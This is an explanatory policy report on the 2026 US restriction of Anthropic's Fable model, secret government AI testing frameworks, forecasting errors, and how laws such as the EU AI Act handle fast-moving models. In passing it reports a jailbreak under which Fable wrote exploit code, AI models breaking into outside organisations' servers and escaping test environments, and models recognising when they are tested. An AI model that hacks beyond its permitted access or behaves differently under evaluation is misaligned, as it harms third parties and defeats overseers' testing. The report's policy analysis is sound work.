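Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the authority to act. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company is "exporting" anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt, since customers usually use an AI model over the internet and never receive a copy. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June letter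 from Rep. Liccardo's office, described the order as an apparently significant new use of export controls.

At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said that is-informed letters, unlike licences, did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This makes the letters quick to issue, but it also removes people who might notice a mistake.

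The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which it had put on a national security blacklist earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amazon's finding was a reason for concern, and the earlier dispute does not show that the June order was retaliation. But because the government kept its evidence secret, outsiders could not easily rule retaliation out.

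On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about what Amazon's examples showed. The government may still have been right to act, because it may have had unpublished evidence and nobody had publicly shown how far the jailbreak could go.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government could approve its users one by one. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

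In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure does not measure how well Fable resists other techniques. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product less useful to customers.

Fortune reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The change Anthropic describes was to a filter that blocks certain requests. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend, so a technical reader might think that the government had examined or changed Fable's values.

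Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria, which can be applied to Amazon's finding:

| Criterion | What it measures | What is publicly known about Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Other models matched the reported results, according to Anthropic |
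| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it makes possible | Anthropic calls it narrow, and the government has not published its view |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Fable wrote code to exploit one flaw, but nobody reported a real attack |
| Discoverability | How easily other people could obtain the technique | Amazon's paper was not public |

With these criteria, Amodei and Bessent could have said which part of the finding they disagreed about. Both sides would still have needed evidence to fill in the last column. Companies that sell AI models wrote the draft, and they would benefit from a scale that counts most jailbreaks as minor.

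### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of "voluntary"

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to a small group of customers. OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited preview and that the company had told officials who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe stronger control, in which the government had to approve customers before they could use the model. According to The Next Web (2026), no American company had previously launched a frontier model with a government-managed access list.

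The government only made a request of OpenAI, whereas its order to Anthropic carried criminal and civil penalties. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the request came two weeks after the shutdown of Fable. In July, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The process in the June executive order is voluntary, but companies that stay out of it know that the government may restrict their models anyway.

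### The silence at CAISI

In May CAISI signed agreements to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release and renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources. CNN reports that the restrictions covered all communication with the public, as well as meetings with other agencies.

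This stemmed from a disagreement over who should test the most powerful models. CNN's sources said that some officials preferred the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. CAISI had about 30 employees and a budget of less than $15 million a year. A short pause might have been sensible while officials settled who was in charge, but it came in the month when the public most needed a neutral account of Fable's safeguards. The British institute still reported the test of Kimi K3 that it and CAISI ran together in July.

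By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent part of the Commerce Department. This could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that the White House disliked.

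### A framework that stayed secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models by 3 August. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the government did not disclose what it would measure or when companies would start using the framework. The framework is not classified, but an official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

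The companies taking part could see the review framework. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that developers of open-source models were largely left out. Small developers therefore had to guess at rules that their largest competitors had read. Legislators also knew less about the government's testing policy than the companies lobbying them did.

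On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not request the classified benchmark or its threshold. It sued on 1 September. It argued that outside evaluators could not tell whether the government was testing for failures like the one at Hugging Face, or whether their own work duplicated the government's.

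CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished later in September. The lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by the middle of the month, but officials had blacked out nearly everything in them, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides then reached an agreement over the documents. The administration later declined to produce the key ones anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

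### A proposal for outside assessors

The government could let more people check its decisions without publishing its cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that the executive order gives the director of the NSA too much unchecked power. The director sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is responsible for catching mistakes.

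Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, would act as third-party assessors, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already do cybersecurity work for the government, have secure facilities, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The government already uses a similar process to approve cloud computing services.

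The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them, so a centre might hesitate to contradict the NSA. But an assessor with a security clearance could examine evidence that journalists and most legislators cannot see, and a written disagreement would give Congress something specific to ask about.

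An outside assessor would also take time. The federation considers the delay manageable, which is plausible for a planned 30-day review but less so for a case like Fable's, in which the government acted within about a day of Jassy's call to Bessent. The Commerce Department also used export law, so assessors working under the executive order would have had no automatic role. To help in an emergency, they would need to be on call and have the right to see evidence from any agency that wanted to restrict a model. They could then have tried Amazon's technique on harder tasks while a temporary restriction was in force.

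The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with advice from the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as whether it runs critical infrastructure. When Mythos 5 returned in June, the government did not disclose which organisations could use it or how it had chosen them. Public criteria would let a rural hospital or a small software company check whether it qualified, and would make favouritism easier to spot, without revealing how to get past a model's safeguards.

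## Technical and political timescales

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised his concerns with the Treasury Secretary. It could act that quickly because it used an export law Congress had passed in 2018. A new law usually takes years, and developers replace their models many times before it takes effect.

### How long each step takes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Mythos 5 two months later, on 9 June. Over the winter, Claude Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's account of predictions that were too low.

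Technical standards take much longer. The EU's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", which set out in detail how a company can meet a legal requirement. Regulators presume that a company following one complies with that requirement. *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable by the European Parliament's research service, records that the European Commission requested the first of these standards in May 2023. The first took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

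| Step | Example | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review before release | US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409 |
| One leading model to the next | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 2 months | Anthropic |
| One leading model to the next | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months | *I underestimated AI capabilities again* |
| Useful life of a benchmark | SWE-bench Pro, from OpenAI's recommendation to its withdrawal | 5 months | OpenAI |
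| Useful life of a benchmark | SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | OpenAI |
| Writing a technical standard | First AI Act standard, from request to legal effect | 3 years 5 months | Digital Policy Alert |
| Bill to enforcement | AI Act, general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | European Parliament |
| Bill to enforcement | AI Act, last of the high-risk rules | 7 years 3 months | European Parliament |

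An earlier draft of the US executive order included a 90-day review, which would have lasted longer than either gap between releases. This helps explain why developers might prefer a 30-day review, although they can work on the next model while the government tests the current one.

The table somewhat overstates the problem. Many releases are minor updates, and a law against discrimination in hiring doesn't need rewriting whenever a chatbot improves. The mismatch matters most for rules that refer to a particular test, score or level of ability.

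### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026.

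The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

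Legislators explained in the preamble that they had delayed the date because the standards and the national authorities that would check compliance were both behind schedule. Keeping the original date would have made companies meet the legal requirements before anyone had agreed how to show compliance.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025. The Commission then extended it to August 2025, according to the European Parliament, or to August 2026, according to the standards committee's presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Most of the standards missed both dates.

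The committee says the delay arose because the work is complex and the first of its kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Participants come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers and consumer groups. *What happened*, a commentary on the delay, adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

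In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to an exceptional shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets a positive result in its public consultation, they can skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to work from a text whose faults reviewers have already pointed out.

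The first standard covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a fundamental step towards compliance, but it does not provide a method for testing models. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption of compliance as following a standard would. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the first took as long as the quality management standard, it would arrive in about June 2030.

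The EU can legislate faster when it wants to. Its data protection authorities gave their opinion on the amending law in January 2026, and the law was in force by the end of July. It postpones the high-risk rules and, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators did not need an evaluation to establish that such systems exist and hurt people. They also required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards instead of naming a particular one, which might soon be out of date.

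### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that an ability doubles every *d* months and that a law takes *L* months from drafting to enforcement. By then, models will have improved on that measure by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

A difference of a few months in the doubling time *d* greatly changes the factor. If a law takes 24 months, the factor is about 11 when *d* is 7 months and 64 when *d* is 4 months.

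Most estimates of the doubling time *d* come from METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original chart. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same idea to a separate benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, plus or minus about a month.

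| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | 3 times | 11 times |
| 4.8 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 6 times | 32 times |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | METR | 17 times | 295 times |

Later results fit the faster estimates better. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Over the next twenty months, that would have grown to about six hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 27 hours if it doubled every four. Faisal's November 2026 report put the time horizon of recent models at about a working week. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and its margins of error are wide, so this is only a rough check.

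The formula also gives the time it will take models to reach a legal threshold. If legislators set the threshold at ten times the level of the best current model, models will reach it after 3.3 doublings. That takes 23 months at the slowest rate in the table and less than 10 at the fastest, so the threshold could be out of date before the law takes effect.

The factor applies only to what *d* measures, so a model with a time horizon 64 times longer is not 64 times as dangerous.

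### Why the trend may not hold

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to METR's data. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even if growth is exponential, the analysis gives a doubling time of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which means 26- to 90-fold growth over two years.

The measurements also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the implied growth over two years from a factor of about 104 to about 295. As of March, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had little basis for measuring the models that mattered most to the trend.

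Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete could slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Developers could increase spending on this training quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The analysis projects that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizeable share of their computing. Naam argues that progress on real work is already slower. He found that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied.

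AI progress could also speed up, because AI now does some of the research that produces better AI. Newsroom America reported that a METR study in November suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Legislators therefore cannot treat any one figure as a prediction. But even the slowest estimate in the table implies an elevenfold change over a two-year legislative process.

### Forecasts that were too low

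If laws take years, legislators have to write them partly for models that do not exist yet. Forecasts of AI progress could help, but recent ones have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
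| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (Todd and most forecasters) | None so far |

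Todd expected higher FrontierMath scores than most of his fellow panelists did. He forecast that models would reach 97% in 2030, so a rule timed to that forecast would have come more than three years late. Corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026 raised models' scores, which accounts for some of the difference. But models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, before the corrections, and he had predicted 32% for a year later.

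The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

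He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. They follow a kind of curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly.

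The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI company leaders did best, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Over this period, a legislator who ignored the leaders' forecasts would have been less accurate, even though legislators have good reason to distrust forecasts from people with something to sell.

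Other forecasters did better than Todd's panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The exception was Cybench, where models beat the forecast by 20 points. Cybench tests hacking, the ability that most worried governments in 2026.

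Forecasters underestimated the models but were right that AI would not yet have large effects on the economy, so it would be a mistake to move every forecast earlier. If legislators had used benchmark scores to time a law on mass unemployment, the law would have come too early. Todd's own prediction for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also turn out too high.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

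Outside testers usually get access to a model only shortly before its release or afterwards. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, tested public models for METR's November update. If a developer's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, that adds six months to *L*. If time horizons double every four months, legislators who rely on public evidence would then be judging from a model with about a third of the internal model's time horizon.

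In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually close access to internal evidence so that it could study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

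Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing such details might worsen the mismatch between technology and law. Naam nevertheless calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic's reason is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to officials who can keep it secret.

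European regulators have a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims, including those about evaluation results.

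### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act before enough evidence is available, but waiting may leave people exposed to a danger until it is too late to prevent it.

The British scholar David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favoring decisions that would be cheap to reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

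The US government could restore access to Fable after 18 days because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. Nobody can take back a model whose weights are public. Collingridge's advice would therefore justify asking for stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes the weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

The dilemma does not apply equally to every risk. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, a newsletter summary of Bengio and colleagues' report, separates harms that are already happening, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent, from uncertain ones such as losing control of AI systems. Legislators have less excuse to wait for more evidence about fraud than about loss of control.

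#### Producing the evidence sooner

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy argue that legislators can ease the dilemma by using the law to produce evidence. Legislators could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm after release. They could also protect independent researchers from legal action, because company terms of service often forbid the attacks that researchers use to test safeguards. Legislators could then agree in advance how they would respond to particular results. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive may still agree on such a plan.

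Critics worry that demands for evidence become a reason to do nothing. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay rules for years, and an AI company can do the same by asking for one more study. Legislators can also be faulted for not producing evidence, even though developers hold much of it.

Most supporters of evidence-based policy accept the tobacco example, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A law that requires companies to test and report needs little proof of danger, because it costs relatively little and its purpose is to find out more. It is harder to decide whether to restrict a model while the tests are still inconclusive. That decision depends on how bad the harm could be, whether the restriction is reversible and who would bear the consequences of a mistake.

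#### Slow law as a protection

Some people see slow legislation as an advantage. Consultation gives those affected by a law time to point out its faults, and a government that must persuade a legislature cannot easily act against a company it dislikes. Faster legislation could also have locked in bad tests. For example, a 2024 law that set a threshold on SWE-bench Verified would have relied on a misleading benchmark by early 2026.

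Speaker Mike Johnson doubts that new restrictions are needed. In September 2026 he said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His objection to a moratorium does not apply to a law that only requires testing.

Governments still make decisions while legislators deliberate, which weakens the case for slow law. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable with a private letter and an untested use of export law. President Trump has argued against new restrictions, saying the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If Congress does not legislate, officials will use those older powers, with fewer of the protections that slow lawmaking is supposed to provide.

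### When politicians need answers before testers have them

Political debate about an incident can begin before detailed technical findings are available. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Representative Ted Lieu was discussing unauthorised hacks on television by 6 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack. When Lieu spoke, the public did not have the evidence to judge why the hacks had happened or which rule would have prevented them.

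Explaining an incident takes much longer than confirming it. After the attack on a GitHub project, the UK AI Security Institute carried out more than 3,000 simulated runs and still could not fully explain why newer models did better.

Regulators may wait months for basic facts. According to Uuk, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

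Political attention to AI may fade before researchers have answers. In mid-September, after industry leaders had warned of national security risks, members of Congress from both parties called for safeguards. But Roll Call reported that no bill had enough support to pass and that a vote before the November elections was unlikely. On the day the story appeared, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch, according to several who attended.

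The proposed bills needed very different amounts of evidence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Energy Department, which would make sense even if nobody yet knew how common the incidents were. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. To use that power well, officials would need to know quickly whether a model was still causing harm and whether shutting it down would stop it.

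Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of any still pending in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. The new Congress may be more willing to act, but if Anthropic keeps to its early 2026 pace, it will release about ten more leading models during that Congress's two-year term.

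After an incident, testers can make their early answers more useful by separating what they know from what they are still investigating. Within a day or two, they may be able to confirm which model was involved and whether it is still running. They may need weeks to establish how the incident happened, and months to establish how often the model would do the same thing elsewhere. An official who hears all three timescales at the start is less likely to treat the first answer as final.

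## Writing rules that depend on imperfect tests

Suppose a legislator drafts this rule: "Developers shall prove that the model is safe." No developer could comply with it, because no test can prove that a model will never cause harm. The rule also does not define "safe", so a regulator could use it against almost any company. To make the rule workable, the legislator has to decide which models it covers, what developers must do, who tests the models, what happens after a bad or missing result, and how to update the rule when the tests change.

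### The main laws and proposals

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three state texts.

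Congress has only proposals. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework without legislative text (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The same article, published before the November elections, reported that she might chair the committee again if Democrats won the Senate.

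Cantwell also co-sponsored S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill on voluntary testing standards. MeriTalk reports that a version of it cleared the committee in 2024. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists no action on the current bill since 19 March, and the bill will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
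|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines possible since 2 August | Above 10²⁵ training operations, or chosen by the Commission | "Without undue delay" | 3% of yearly sales |
| California SB 53 | Law | Above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
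| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Above 10²⁶ operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $50 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |
| Cantwell framework | Principles only | Frontier models | Reports required | Undecided |
| S. 3952 | In committee | Models whose developers volunteer | None | None |

### Which models the rule covers

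The EU, the states and the draft federal act all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, while California's and New York's laws would not cover it.

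This kind of threshold is easy to apply. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross it. They then have two weeks to notify the European Commission, under the articles reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. Their estimates of training compute must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For the model above, an error of that size could mean the true figure is 8.4 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

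However, training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy". The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under the guidelines, for example, a model that exceeds this threshold but can only transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose.

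The threshold can also miss capable models because it leaves out the compute a model uses after training, which made a large difference in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models every year.

A capability threshold comes closer to what legislators care about, and the AI Act has one as well. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Legislators do not have to revise this standard, because it rises as models improve. But a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack might meet it this year and fall short next year only because other models have improved, even though the attack would do just as much damage. A threshold based on the type of attack a model can carry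 out would avoid this problem.

A capability threshold also depends on a test, which the developer usually runs. If a low score exempts a model from the law, the developer has a reason to test it with few tokens and poor tools. A training compute threshold doesn't create that incentive, although a developer could stop training just below it.

Legislators can use training compute to decide which developers have to test, and the test results to decide which models need stricter controls. If the compute threshold is too low, some developers will pay for unnecessary tests, and if it is too high, a dangerous model may go unexamined. The EU allows for both mistakes. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does. Cantwell's framework would apply "heightened review and oversight" to models with dangerous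 capabilities.

The draft federal act adds revenue thresholds of $50 million for its basic duties and $500 million for the heaviest ones. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but not to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and have no duties under the draft.

### Unreleased models and the EU investigations

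Neither kind of threshold determines whether the law applies to a model before its release. The AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the EU market. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

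The exemption became important after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems in summer 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

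The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December, Bloomberg quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because they happened during testing. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. It could also answer that the Act's exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of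 risk assessment during internal research.

The companies could reply that nobody planned a real-world test. In Anthropic's case, Claude reached the real internet only because of a configuration mistake. A court might therefore have to decide whether a test counts as "real-world" based on what the testers intended or on what the model actually reached. It would also matter whether the models were already on sale, since the exemption applies only to activity before release.

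American legislators have dealt with internal use more directly. The state laws and the draft federal act require large developers to cover it in their published plans. The draft would also require them to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including models they have not released.

Exempting research makes sense because testers have to run dangerous models to find out what they can do, and a rule that covered every experiment would slow them down. A narrower rule could apply once a company gives a model access to the internet or to the company's own important systems. A model in a sealed test environment would stay exempt if its developer could show that the environment was sealed.

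### What developers have to do

If a law named a test and a pass mark, companies would know exactly what to do, and a court could easily tell whether they had done it. But the test could lose its value before the law took effect. SWE-bench Pro, for example, stayed useful for only months.

Legislators can instead refer to a technical standard that another body writes and revises. Under Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set and update standards for frontier models. S. 3952 would have a centre within the institute support voluntary testing standards and check whether existing tests work. Those checks would help whoever later has to choose among the tests.

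The AI Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". "Standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, because people need time to agree on a protocol, and by then the best testers may have moved on to other methods. A developer might have to choose between an older test that lets regulators compare its model with others and a newer one that is better at finding the danger. The best response is probably to run both and report both results.

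The American state laws instead require a large developer to write and publish its own plan, stating which levels of risk would concern it and what it will do about them. The draft federal act would require the same, and would also require the developer to follow the plan. A regulator can enforce this without deciding which test is best, since it only has to compare what the company did with what it promised. A company could still comply easily by promising little, which the draft tries to prevent by having an outside auditor judge whether the plan itself is adequate.

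### Who tests, and with what access

If developers run all the tests, a regulator has to trust their skill and honesty. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can instead evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including the model's weights and source code.

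This access matters because some signs that a model recognises a test appear only in its internal activity. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can make a developer switch off any logging of the evaluation, which helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

The AI Office may not have enough testers to use its testing powers. In the months before its full powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can bring in outside experts, but it must consider whether they had a contract with the developer or any other AI company in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators regularly work with developers, so the office would lose people it needs if it read this rule strictly,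 but a loose reading would weaken the independence the rule is meant to protect.

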